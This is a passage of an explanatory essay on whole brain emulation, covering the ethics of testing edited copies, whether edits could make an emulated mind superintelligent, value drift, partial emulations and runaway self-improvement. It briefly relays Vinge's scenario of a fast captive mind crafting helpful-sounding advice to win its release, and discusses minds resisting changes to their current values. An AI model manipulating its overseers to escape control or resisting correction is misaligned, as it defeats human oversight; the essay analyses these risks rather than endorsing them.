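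The company might claim self-defence, because an emulation with the wrong goals could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the destroyed copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the company had created the danger itself. They also argue that consent is not valid if it rests on earlier deception and brainwashing.

The objection about consent is weaker when the original is an ordinary adult who agrees to the tests before anyone copies her. But she would be agreeing on behalf of copies who might later disagree, or be too damaged to say so. Volunteers in medical research can withdraw at any time, but a copy that withdrew might want to go on living, and the team would then have to keep running it. The people who volunteer may also be poor templates for a more powerful mind, because someone who doesn't mind the creation and deletion of thousands of damaged versions of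 herself may be less cautious than most people in other ways.

Moral and legal limits could slow the loop a hundredfold. The team could complete 1,200 rounds a year without interruptions, but only 12 if a human ethics board that met once a month had to approve each one. Gizmodo's report of a talk by Sandberg raises the question of whether emulations would have a right to live in real time. Under such a right, a round that would otherwise take 7.3 hours would take a month.

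Limits on the number of copies would change the method. With ten copies per round, the winner would on average be only 1.1 units better than the average edited copy, so random edits that did 2 units of harm would be pointless. The team would first have to learn more about the brain so that it could choose edits it had reason to think were safe.

Other safeguards would be less demanding. The team could stop a test as soon as a copy showed distress, which would also free computers for other work. It could also try each edit on emulated animals, or on models of single brain regions, before making any human copies. The mouse experiments suggest that this kind of screening could rule out many bad ideas with little effort. But a model that could predict how an edit would make a person feel might have to reproduce so much of that person's brain that it deserved the same protection as a human copy.

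## Could changes make an emulated mind more intelligent than any human?

Suppose an emulated mathematician is stuck on a proof. Her engineers find a way to run her program with a hundredth of the computing power, so she can think a hundred times faster, or a hundred copies of her can work at once. This will help if all she needed was more time, but if the proof is beyond her, she will only find that out sooner, and the engineers would have to change how she thinks before she could get any further.

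The two changes require different knowledge, though both could be called "optimising" the emulation. To reduce the computation the program needs, engineers have to know which details of the brain they can leave out. To improve the mind, they have to know which details matter and what would work better in their place.

More efficient software could greatly reduce the computing an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling the ion channels in each neuron takes 10,000 times as much computing as modelling only its spikes. If engineers found that the channels made no difference, they could run the same mind with a ten-thousandth of the computing. They could also skip idle parts of the brain or write better code. Sotala cites a test problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about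 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

An emulation probably wouldn't gain as much from better algorithms. Programmers working on the planning problem could replace the old method with any other that found a good plan. Engineers working on an emulation would have much less freedom, because its program has to reproduce a particular brain, including its mistakes. They could also damage the mind without noticing. For example, a simplified emulation might chat normally but play chess worse than before, which nobody would discover until it played.

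### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, as in a company. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. With more efficient programs and enough hardware, emulations of an unedited human brain could provide speed or numbers, but quality would require edits.

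In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He thought even such a mind could be dangerous. If its captors thought a million times more slowly, it would have years to devise helpful-sounding advice that led to its release. But he expected a mind of higher quality to differ from human minds far more profoundly. To show why, he asked whether a dog with an extremely fast mind would reach any human insight, even after living through a thousand years.

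Almost certainly not, but extra time helps a human more than a dog. People can write down a half-finished idea and return to it, learn from what others have written, and build tools for things their brains do badly. Human brains have probably changed little in the last 50,000 years, yet people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft in that time. That took billions of people, though, and a single fast mind might stay stuck in its own habits. Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. It might burn out even sooner, since at a million times real time it would live through two centuries in under two hours.

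Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, a team of fast emulated neuroscientists might work out how to improve their own brains, which a fast dog never would. Vinge's question about the dog is therefore a good argument against expecting speed to produce new kinds of insight directly, but a weaker one against expecting it to lead to them eventually. Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

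It's less clear how much having more minds would help. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter Phil Goetz notes that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton. He estimates that the number of significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science is organised, because scientists can't read or even notice most of what others publish. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries run out. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than a flake with some wires attached. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several sheets in exact positions without any dirt. A million emulated scientists would face both problems. However, Goetz's estimate relies on lists of famous discoveries, which have limited room no matter how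 much scientists discover.

### Starting from the best human brains

The people doing the scanning could start with an exceptional brain. If they scanned one of the best mathematicians alive, an edit that would make other people as good as her wouldn't make her emulation any better at mathematics. Natural variation shows what human neurons can do, but choosing a good brain to scan already captures much of the benefit of that variation.

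Engineers might still be able to combine talents in one emulation. The person with the best memory for numbers is probably not the best at learning languages, and an emulation with both gifts would be unusual. Neurons can support each of these talents, because somebody has it, but we don't know whether one brain could have them all at full strength. Engineers also couldn't simply copy the talents from other people.

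### Would more neurons help?

The simplest way to go beyond any human might be to add neurons. The usual evidence that this would help is that people with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most reasonable ways of analysing the data gave a figure in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 from a single British sample of 18,426 people.

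At a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ scores. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so people whose brains are one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average score about 3.6 points higher on average. If the relationship held far outside the human range, doubling a brain's volume would add about 36 points, which would put an average person in the top 1% but not above every human.

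That calculation assumes that the extra volume causes the higher scores, which may be only partly true. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* reports genetic evidence that ability also influences brain size. Men also have larger brains than women on average, but their average intelligence differs little or not at all, so other features of the brain must make up for the difference in size.

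Brain volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than humans, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that they have only 6 to 11 billion neurons in the cortex, compared with 12 to 16 billion in humans. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* gives figures of 16.3 billion for humans and about 8 billion for chimpanzees. The extra neurons in humans seem to be mostly of the same kinds. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that humans and other great apes have the same cortical layers with the same mix of cell types, though humans have more distinct areas. This might suggest that doubling the number of neurons again would produce another leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

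The differences between people count against this. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies that counted cortical neurons, and in each the highest count was at least about twice the lowest. In one, the counts ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion. If doubling the neurons were enough to produce a gap as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees, some healthy people would differ from each other that much, and none do. Some of the spread may be measurement error, since the averages of the three studies range from 10.2 to 21 billion. Even so, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is probably due in large part to how human brains are organised, and to language and a long childhood.

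Experiments on animals give better evidence that extra neurons can help. The gene *ARHGAP11B*, which only humans have, increases the number of cells that produce cortical neurons. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* cites an experiment in which researchers gave the gene to mice. The mice grew a larger cortex with more upper-layer neurons, kept these neurons into adulthood, and showed better cognitive abilities.

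The evidence from fish is more mixed. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend their finding that female guppies bred for large brains beat small-brained females at a learning task. Two other researchers had interpreted the finding differently. After five generations of breeding, the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons. But in a later experiment with 96 females from the same breeding lines, reported in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, brain size made no difference to how the fish approached a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching.

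All these animals had their extra neurons from early in life, and their brains wired themselves around the added cells. This also happens naturally in flies. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compares a fly that had about 2,600 Kenyon cells (the smell-memory neurons) on each side of its brain with another that had 1,917 on the side that researchers mapped. Giving models of both brains the same simulated odour training would be an easy first test of whether the extra cells are useful.

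An emulated adult would get its new neurons all at once, in a brain that had finished growing without them. To get the benefit seen in mice, engineers might have to start with an emulated infant, let it grow a larger cortex, and raise it. Twenty years of childhood and education would take about ten weeks at 100 times real time. But the engineers would need a model of how brains develop, which they wouldn't need to emulate an adult, and they would end up with a new person instead of an improved version of an existing one.

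### Working memory and a cortex for code

In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom says that people can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at a time. *Everything and More*, by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), describes a classic 1960 experiment that shows this limit. Volunteers briefly saw three rows of four letters. When asked afterwards for as many letters as possible, they could name only three or four. But if the experimenter picked out one row just after the letters disappeared, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. So they had taken in most of the letters, and the limit arose at a later stage.

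Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might grasp at a glance relationships that people can only work through slowly. Someone who could hold forty ideas in mind might see how all the parts of an economic model affect one another, while an economist today has to follow them a few at a time. This seems plausible, because people with more working memory tend to reason better. But an engineer couldn't raise an emulation's working memory from four ideas to forty by changing a single number in its file. If the limit arises because active ideas interfere with each other, adding neurons might not raise it.

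Long-term storage would be easier to add but may be less useful. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult remembers about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. He says people take in information so slowly that it's unclear whether anyone fills their memory in a lifetime.

The most ambitious proposal is to add new mental modules, parts of the mind that each specialise in one kind of information. Bostrom points out that seeing feels much easier than textbook geometry, although seeing takes a massive amount of computation. The brain has dedicated machinery for vision and does most of the work unconsciously. A mind with similar machinery for engineering or business strategy might find those subjects as easy as seeing.

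Sotala describes an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code the way the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, because their visual system picks out what stays the same when the lighting changes. A codic cortex would do this for programs. For example, two common programs compute the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One works up from the start, and the other calls itself to find the two earlier numbers. Their code looks different, but a mind with a codic cortex would see at once that they do the same thing.

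It couldn't work for every program, because Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no method can always tell whether two programs do the same thing. Vision has similar limits, which is why optical illusions work. Sotala argues that specialised modules succeed by exploiting regularities in the problems they usually handle, and the programs people write have many such regularities.

There is some evidence that the human cortex can take on jobs it didn't evolve for. When children learn to read, part of their visual cortex starts to specialise in written words, though writing is only about 5,000 years old. Experienced programmers may already have something similar for code. A designed module such as the codic cortex would have to do much better than years of practice, and so far only its function has been described. Nobody has worked out how it would be wired or how the rest of the brain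 would learn to use it.

Such a module might also leave a mind no better at deciding which programs were worth writing. IEET, a technology ethics institute, makes a similar point in its commentary on Sotala's survey. It accepts that the advantages he lists are real, but argues that people who believe machines will build ever more intelligent machines still have to show that these advantages are the right kind.

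### The Algernon argument

If a small change to the brain could make people much more intelligent, we might expect it to have evolved already. Yudkowsky (1996) stated this as a rule in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon* whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last.

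The reasoning is that a mutation could produce a simple change, so such a change has probably occurred many times among our ancestors. If it had helped them to leave more descendants, it would have spread. Since people don't have it, it must have had some drawback. One likely drawback, according to Yudkowsky, is that improving one ability takes neurons away from others. He adds that the rest of the mind may be tuned to the existing balance, so it could lose more than the improved part gains.

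The argument is strong against crude edits, such as making the whole cortex more excitable. Genes already affect how easily neurons fire, so our ancestors must have included people with slightly more excitable brains, and some of them probably had epilepsy. The argument also gives reason to expect that most random edits would do harm.

Yudkowsky compares Algernon's law to Murphy's law, which engineers have to allow for but can work around, and he never meant it to rule out enhancement. The post *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* says that anyone who wants a large improvement has to add resources, such as neurons, and then explain why evolution hasn't added them. An emulation's owners could add neurons by buying more computers, but they would still need that explanation.

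### Why evolution might have missed an improvement

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the objection into a test for any proposed enhancement by asking why, if it would be an improvement, people haven't already evolved that way. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, developed the test further and accepted three general answers, all of which apply to emulations.

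**Changed trade-offs.** The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. Doubling a 20-watt brain would take roughly 400 extra kilocalories a day. That could have been fatal in a famine, but today a large sandwich would supply it. The birth canal also limits the size of a baby's head. Neither limit is a reason against enlarging an emulation's brain, because an emulation doesn't need food or have to be born. The demands on the brain have changed too. Our ancestors had to watch for predators and find their way home, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that giving up some of those abilities for better abstract reasoning could now be worthwhile.

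Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, which are not always the traits people want. Someone who thought about number theory for sixteen hours a day would probably have left few children in the Stone Age, but might make an excellent emulated mathematician.

Some designs are out of evolution's reach. It could not have put silicon chips in the brain. It can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse, even if a large one would be an improvement. The appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, and a surgeon can remove it in one operation, but evolution would have to shrink it gradually, and a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected.

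Useful mutations can also take a very long time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% and starts out in one person in 10,000. It takes about 9,200 generations to reach half the population. At 25 years per generation that is 230,000 years, so a modest improvement could have appeared early in our species' history and still be uncommon. (They call the mutation recessive, but a recessive one would take millions of generations, because at first almost nobody would inherit the two copies it needs.)

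The table shows how the main obstacles to a larger or better brain would change for an emulation.

| Obstacle for living brains | For an emulation |
|---|---|
| Energy from food | Gone, but more neurons need more computers and electricity |
| Size of the skull and birth canal | Gone |
| Signals take longer to cross a larger brain | Engineers can set the delays in the model, within the limits of the hardware |
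| A longer childhood is dangerous | Safer, and short in calendar time, but just as long for the child |
| Each small step has to be useful | Gone, if engineers know which changes to combine |
| Parts of the brain depend on each other | Unchanged |

It would be hard to know which changes to combine. Yudkowsky hopes for packages of edits in which each edit would do harm alone but all of them together would help, and which evolution would take aeons to assemble. A team would struggle to find such packages by trial and error. With a thousand possible edits, it could test each one alone in a thousand copies, but it would need about 500,000 copies to test every pair and 166 million to test every group of three. To find a package of twenty, the team would need to understand the brain well enough to design the package.

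Some edits would still fail the test. An emulation wouldn't need sleep to save energy, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that sleep also has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so removing the need for it could do damage. For the same reason, an engineer who can't explain why a circuit is built the way it is should be slow to change it.

Passing the test shows only that an improvement isn't ruled out. Bostrom and colleagues give appetite as an example. Our ancestors needed to crave fatty food, but most people today don't need to, so a drug that reduces the craving should be possible. They admit that decades of effort had brought little success when they wrote. In the same year, a large trial of semaglutide, which imitates a gut hormone, found that patients lost about 15% of their weight. Their optimism was justified, but the test hadn't identified which hormone to imitate.

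### Would a copied mind be motivated to think?

Mandelbaum has doubts about an earlier step, the plan to copy human-level minds in enormous numbers, edited or not, and set them to work on building a superintelligence. He thinks the copies might not want to do anything.

Mandelbaum's argument starts with the chemicals that a wiring map leaves out, such as dopamine and serotonin. They can switch a whole circuit on or off, and even in the roundworm they affect every neuron and synapse. They also strongly affect people's moods and drives, which drugs can change quickly without altering the wiring. A copy made from the wiring alone might therefore have no motivation. Without desires it might not have beliefs either, since many philosophers think a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to cause action. Mandelbaum says such copies would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew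 how to control.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a connectome will be enough, but few people who plan emulations rely on a connectome alone. One of the levels in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap already tracks the concentrations of these chemicals. Mandelbaum answers that each step below the neuron makes emulation less practical, and that copying a brain molecule by molecule looks unfeasible. That's true, but an emulation could include detail below the neuron without modelling every molecule. By the roadmap's estimates, modelling single molecules would take a billion billion times as much computing as tracking the concentrations.

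He also raises a problem that extra detail might not solve. On what he calls the biological theory, consciousness depends on the biology of neurons, so no computer model could feel anything. Desire and motivation seem to involve feelings, so an unfeeling copy might have neither. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled the theory out.

Even if it is true, the copies wouldn't necessarily sit idle. If dopamine gets a living person out of bed by changing how certain neurons fire, a model that reproduces those changes will get the emulated person out of a virtual bed, whether or not it feels anything, though we might refuse to call that a desire. The theory matters much more for whether such copies could suffer, or whether someone could survive by becoming one.

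The missing chemicals would make it harder to enlarge an emulated brain. If engineers doubled the cortex, they would also have to decide how dopamine and serotonin reached the added cortex and how its neurons responded to them. If they got this wrong, the added cortex might do nothing useful, however well they had wired it.

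## When would an edited emulation stop thinking and wanting like a human?

An edit that made an emulated mathematician better at proofs might also change what she cares about. Brain injuries show that a person's motives can change without any loss of intelligence. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. He still scored in the top few per cent on intelligence tests, so those tests alone would not have revealed any harm from the operation. But he lost several jobs, went bankrupt, divorced twice and could take hours to decide where to have dinner.

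Engineers could change an emulation's motives on purpose or by accident, or so gradually that nobody objects. They could also produce a capable model that was never a whole person.

### Editing motives on purpose

An employer might want an emulation that never gets bored or tired, or one that can work through the week after a friend dies. The employer could deal with tiredness without changing the emulation's motives by restoring a rested snapshot, as Sotala suggests, following Shulman. But the emulation would forget the day's work each time, so this would suit answering customers' questions better than writing a novel.

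Removing a motive without side effects would be harder. If engineers weakened the circuits that make someone miss a dead friend, they might also weaken the ones that make her miss a living friend, and she would have less reason to phone. Removing boredom would probably have side effects too, because the restlessness that makes people abandon a dull job also makes them look for new problems.

A patient known as S.M. shows what losing one motive can be like. A rare disease destroyed both her amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain that help to produce fear. She handled snakes after saying she hated them, and laughed in a haunted house. She also failed to avoid dangerous situations, and people had threatened her with a knife and a gun. Yet when researchers later had her breathe air with extra carbon dioxide, she panicked. The damage had removed most but not all of her fear, and had made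 her less safe. Few people would call S.M. non-human, so an emulation could probably lose one motive and still be recognisably a person.

### Wireheading

Sotala illustrates wireheading with an emulation that convinces itself its dead friends are alive. This differs from removing grief. The deluded emulation still wants its friends to be alive and wrongly believes that they are, whereas an emulation without grief would know they were dead and mind less.

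The emulation had a good reason to refuse the edit, because a delusion wouldn't help its friends. Once edited, though, it has no reason to go back, since it would think an engineer offering to restore its old beliefs was offering to convince it of something false and horrible. It might also need more false beliefs to explain why its friends never answered messages.

Doctors described a milder human case in 1986. A woman with an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain found that the current also gave her pleasure, and she began stimulating herself all day, neglecting her family and her health. At times she begged relatives to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back. Unlike the deluded emulation, she could still see that something was wrong.

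Sotala mentions two possible safeguards. A mind could try to prove mathematically that a change would preserve its goals, or it could test the change on copies first. The proof would need an exact statement of those goals, which nobody can extract from a brain. Testers could easily catch the delusion in a copy by asking about the friends. They would have more trouble detecting an edit that made mediocre proofs seem beautiful to a mathematician.

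### How selection for intelligence could change values

Value drift is unintended change in what a mind wants as people edit it or select among its copies. The team in the earlier example kept whichever of a thousand edited copies scored best on tests of ability. Such tests are fairly easy to mark, but nobody knows how a brain stores values, so the team couldn't check them by reading the file. If the winning edit also changed the copy's values, the next generation would inherit the change without anyone noticing.

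Edits that raise ability would probably often make an emulation stop thinking and wanting like a human, because much smaller changes already affect personality. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the example of the enzyme COMT, where a difference of one amino acid measurably affects how people think. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion. Making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change than either. Salamon, who is otherwise hopeful about emulation, warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

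Small effects could add up over repeated rounds. As a rough calculation, suppose the average edit leaves a copy's concern for strangers unchanged, but the effects of individual edits vary with a standard deviation of one unit. If an edit's effect on concern is unrelated to its effect on ability, the winner's concern is as likely to rise as to fall. Each round starts from the last winner, so the changes accumulate. After ten rounds, the typical change would be √10, or about 3.2 units, in either direction.

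Now suppose edits that raise ability have a slight tendency to reduce concern, with a correlation of −0.2. The winner's true ability is on average 2.3 units above that of the average edited copy, so its concern would be on average 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46 units lower. Over ten rounds, concern would fall by 4.6 units, on top of the random changes. With enough computers, ten rounds would take about three days.

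If the team could measure concern perfectly, it could prevent this with little loss of ability by discarding the less concerned half of the copies in every round and choosing the most able of the rest. The gain in ability would fall from 2.3 units to about 1.9, and the chosen copy would be about 0.6 units more concerned than the average edited copy instead of 0.46 less. So the argument for value drift depends mainly on how badly people measure values, and much less on any conflict between ability and concern. But people care about many things besides strangers, and this method would protect only the values the team thinks to test.

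### Small steps that each version approves

The team might instead ask each version of the emulation whether it approved of the next. This would stop any sudden change that the current version disliked, but not necessarily a gradual one.

The writer Scott Alexander illustrates the problem with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. But for a million dollars, which he could give to good causes, he might take a pill that made him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. That would leave him with slightly less reason to refuse the next one. If each pill removes 1% of his remaining reluctance, 69 pills will halve it. Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a limit before he starts and give a friend the power to enforce it.

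A better safeguard for emulations would be to keep a snapshot of the original person. Every few rounds of edits, the team could wake her, let her talk to the latest version and ask whether to continue. She would judge the whole change instead of just the last step. But whoever controls the snapshots would have a great deal of power. Salamon joked that Big Brother could use resets to keep someone's goals as he wanted them.

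### Could an improved mind stop its own drift?

A mind that cares about strangers has a reason to keep caring, because a less caring version of itself would probably help them less. After a few rounds of improvement, it might understand its own brain well enough to tell which edits would change its values, and redesign the process that selects edits to avoid them.

This works only if the understanding comes early, because a mind would normally protect the values it has at the time, which may no longer be the original person's. In the example with the correlation of −0.2, an emulation that learned to prevent drift after five rounds would already have lost 2.3 units of concern, and it might see no reason to restore them.

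Each version would also need time to study its own brain before the next round, and the authority to refuse the next edit. The team could give it ten subjective years, which would take about five weeks at 100 times real time. A rival team that skipped the study could get through more than a hundred rounds in those five weeks, so everyone able to edit emulations would have to agree to wait. A team could also stop after a few rounds and give the modestly improved minds some other work.

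Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, thinks that an emulation with safeguards could probably improve itself well, but that even one whose edits all went as planned might be corrupted by its new power. Nobody can test any of this yet. But injuries and drugs show that changes to the brain can alter what people want, and preventing such changes in an emulation would require an understanding of values that no mind has so far had. An emulation's values therefore seem likely to drift in the first few rounds of editing, though it is much less certain whether the drift would later stop.

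### Partial brain emulations

So far the team has started with a complete person. A partial brain emulation captures some of what makes a brain capable without reproducing a whole person. For example, a copy of a human cortex might learn as well as the original but have motives its engineers invented. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports a similar worry from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who described an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human and asked what would happen if giving up some humanity brought an advantage.

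Benson-Tilsen argues that researchers would almost certainly produce partial emulations before whole ones, because some properties of neurons are much harder to measure than others. Electrical signals over milliseconds are relatively easy to measure, but the changes in a neuron's shape and gene activity that help people learn happen over hours or days and are harder to capture. Researchers could fill such gaps with machine learning, adjusting the unknown parts until the whole model performed well.

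Many learning rules could make a model perform well, and most of them are not the ones humans use. Benson-Tilsen imagines a model that matches a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as its artificial learning rules change its connections. Builders who rely more on machine learning have less reason to expect the model to have human values.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reaches a similar conclusion from medical evidence. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the brain's second-by-second activity seems fairly robust. Learning is more delicate, and sleep deprivation or a sedative is enough to disrupt it. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore have a recognisable but altered personality, like someone who had taken a drug for years, and an hour's conversation might not reveal the fault.

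### How long would it have to stay human?

In the discussion below Benson-Tilsen's post, one commenter suggested deliberately using short-lived copies. Each would behave like a particular person for a fixed time and then start again, and the copies would divide up a large problem. Benson-Tilsen doubts that copies lasting two minutes, or even thirty, could do important work, because they wouldn't have time to understand the problem or to tell good answers from bad ones. He finds five to ten hours somewhat plausible and thinks a month would probably be enough, but he expects a six-month copy to be about as hard to make as a permanent one.

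The kind of error matters as well as the time. The commenter suggested that random noise in the neurons' spikes might average out, while subtly wrong memories could be far more damaging. Benson-Tilsen expects whole processes to be missing or distorted. Such an emulation might never form new concepts, or might feel no dread of things that should frighten it.

### The 2026 debate over emulation research

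Benson-Tilsen's main objection is that AI companies could use partial results from emulation research. He thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful because it would start with human values. But he expects research that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem to do harm, since an emulated piece of brain that learns well could make AI more capable without making it more humane.

He doubts that researchers could avoid this by working in secret, because the project would be too large and take too long. Copying a brain without trying to understand it wouldn't help much either, because anyone with the tools to copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex. Companies already want such knowledge. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish is developing brain-inspired AI that would use much less power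 than large language models. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists as hoping to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom feared that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first. By this he meant systems that borrow some of the brain's organisation without copying any brain faithfully. (They could run on ordinary computers, so the term doesn't refer to neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2.) Such an AI would lack an emulation's human motives, and its builders might understand it less well than a system they had designed from scratch. Salamon pointed out that faster hardware, better brain imaging and better models of neurons would speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation, and she was unsure which would gain more.

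Byrnes (2023) argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms. A map of these regions would mostly record what one brain has learned, much as the weights of a trained network do, and would reveal little about how it learned. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem, deeper in the brain, would be much more informative, because they contain hundreds of specialised circuits, including those behind hunger and social instincts. Byrnes hopes scientists will understand these circuits before they work out how the cortex learns. Otherwise, people could build minds as capable as ours without knowing how to make them compassionate.

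Replying to Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes estimates that these deep regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map alone wouldn't identify the source of compassion, but it could help researchers choose which groups to study first.

The two agree on more than the title of Benson-Tilsen's post suggests. Byrnes also thinks a project to create complete human emulations would probably do harm, and he expects people to know how to build brain-like AI before they can emulate a person. Benson-Tilsen says his argument isn't mainly about mapping alone. They differ more over timing. Benson-Tilsen thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can) is more likely than not over twenty years away, which makes delay valuable.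 Byrnes puts the chance of that below 50% and is more willing to accept a small acceleration in exchange for knowledge about human motives.

Others doubt that emulation research would speed up AI much. Sandberg and Koene came to this view in the 2019 workshop that Wiley summarises, because people might emulate a brain without discovering its algorithms. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring general AI forward by about a day.

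That estimate is reassuring about the next few grants, but it depends on neuroscience continuing to contribute little to AI. Benson-Tilsen says the contribution has been small so far because brain emulation hasn't got very far. A project that came close to success could be much more useful to AI companies than an average neuroscience project today.

One commenter proposed starting with mice, arguing that an emulated mouse would never become superintelligent. They also noted that researchers can already see every number inside a language model without learning how intelligence works. Benson-Tilsen replied that someone could enlarge the mouse's cortex and train it without a theory of intelligence. This might not work, since adding neurons to a finished brain may not make it more capable. But AI companies could try thousands of variations without worrying whether the result still behaved like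 a mouse.

### What would count as non-human?

There is no agreed test for when an edited emulation would stop thinking and wanting like a human. The McGovern Institute, a neuroscience centre at MIT, quotes a researcher named Brown as saying there is no scientific consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be. Brown also worries that people could sacrifice their health or their agency to build a digital model that isn't really them.

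At least four standards are possible, and an emulation could meet some and fail others. The judgements in this table are rough and assume that each edit has no other side effects.

| Change to the emulation | Behaves like a human? | Wants what humans want? | Organised like a human brain? | Would the original accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 1,000 times faster | Yes, among equally fast minds | Yes | Yes | Probably |
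| Never gets bored | Mostly | Mostly | Nearly | Perhaps |
| Believes dead friends are alive | Mostly | Yes | Nearly | Probably not |
| Sees code as people see objects | Except when programming | Yes | No | Probably |
| Ten rounds of selection for ability | Unknown | Perhaps not | Probably | Unknown |
| Machine learning fills the gaps | At first | Uncertain | Only partly | Probably not |

Behaviour is the easiest sign to observe, but a short test would miss slow changes. Strange behaviour also doesn't always mean that an emulation has stopped thinking and wanting like a human. An unedited emulation that had spent five subjective years alone over a weekend might behave very strangely afterwards.

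Human values vary so widely that it is hard to tell from an emulation's values whether it is still human. When Salamon told her audience that emulations would have our values, she showed a picture of marching soldiers as a reminder that this isn't entirely good news. An emulation may be cruel and still be human, while one that cared equally about every stranger on Earth might not be. People deciding whether to trust an emulation with power should therefore ask what it wants rather than whether it is still human.

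An emulation's internal organisation matters most to scientists who want to learn about brains. It may matter little for other purposes, since a mind with an added coding module could still love the same people. But people know from long experience how human minds tend to behave in new situations, and that experience becomes less useful as a mind's organisation becomes less like ours.

Someone hoping to survive as an emulation would probably care most about whether the original person accepted the edited version. The team would have to ask an unedited snapshot of the original, because an edited mind may approve of itself for the wrong reasons, as a deluded mind can. But the original might reject a version that had changed its mind for good reasons, just as many people at eighteen would be disappointed by who they are at fifty. To judge fairly, the original might need years to get to know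 the new version and follow its arguments, and would change during those years too.

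## Could improvement feed on itself and run away?

If edited emulations became better at brain science than the people who edited them, they could take over improving emulations, and each improvement might make the next one easier. In a speed explosion, fast minds design faster computers and then run on them. In an intelligence explosion, intelligent minds design more intelligent ones. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that either could happen without the other, though they would work particularly well together.

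### The speed explosion

Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the argument, which starts from the rule that "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Suppose a team of emulated engineers starts at human speed and spends two years designing computers that run them twice as fast. On the new computers, they get through the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. After n doublings, the number of years that have passed is

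2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

This total never reaches four, however large n gets. After ten doublings the engineers run about 1,000 times faster than when they started, and 34 hours remain before the four-year mark. After twenty they run a million times faster, and two minutes remain. The infinitely many remaining doublings would have to fit into those two minutes.

Physical limits would end the series of doublings much sooner. The delays in communication between processors described earlier cap speed at about 100 to 1,800 times real time, which allows six to ten doublings. Better networks might add a few more.

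Some readers took the argument as a forecast. In 2001 one applied the shrinking intervals to ordinary computers and calculated that their speed would become infinite in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied on a mailing list that he had meant "a metaphor, not a projection", and that the series could start only when human-level AI researchers were running on the computers they were improving.

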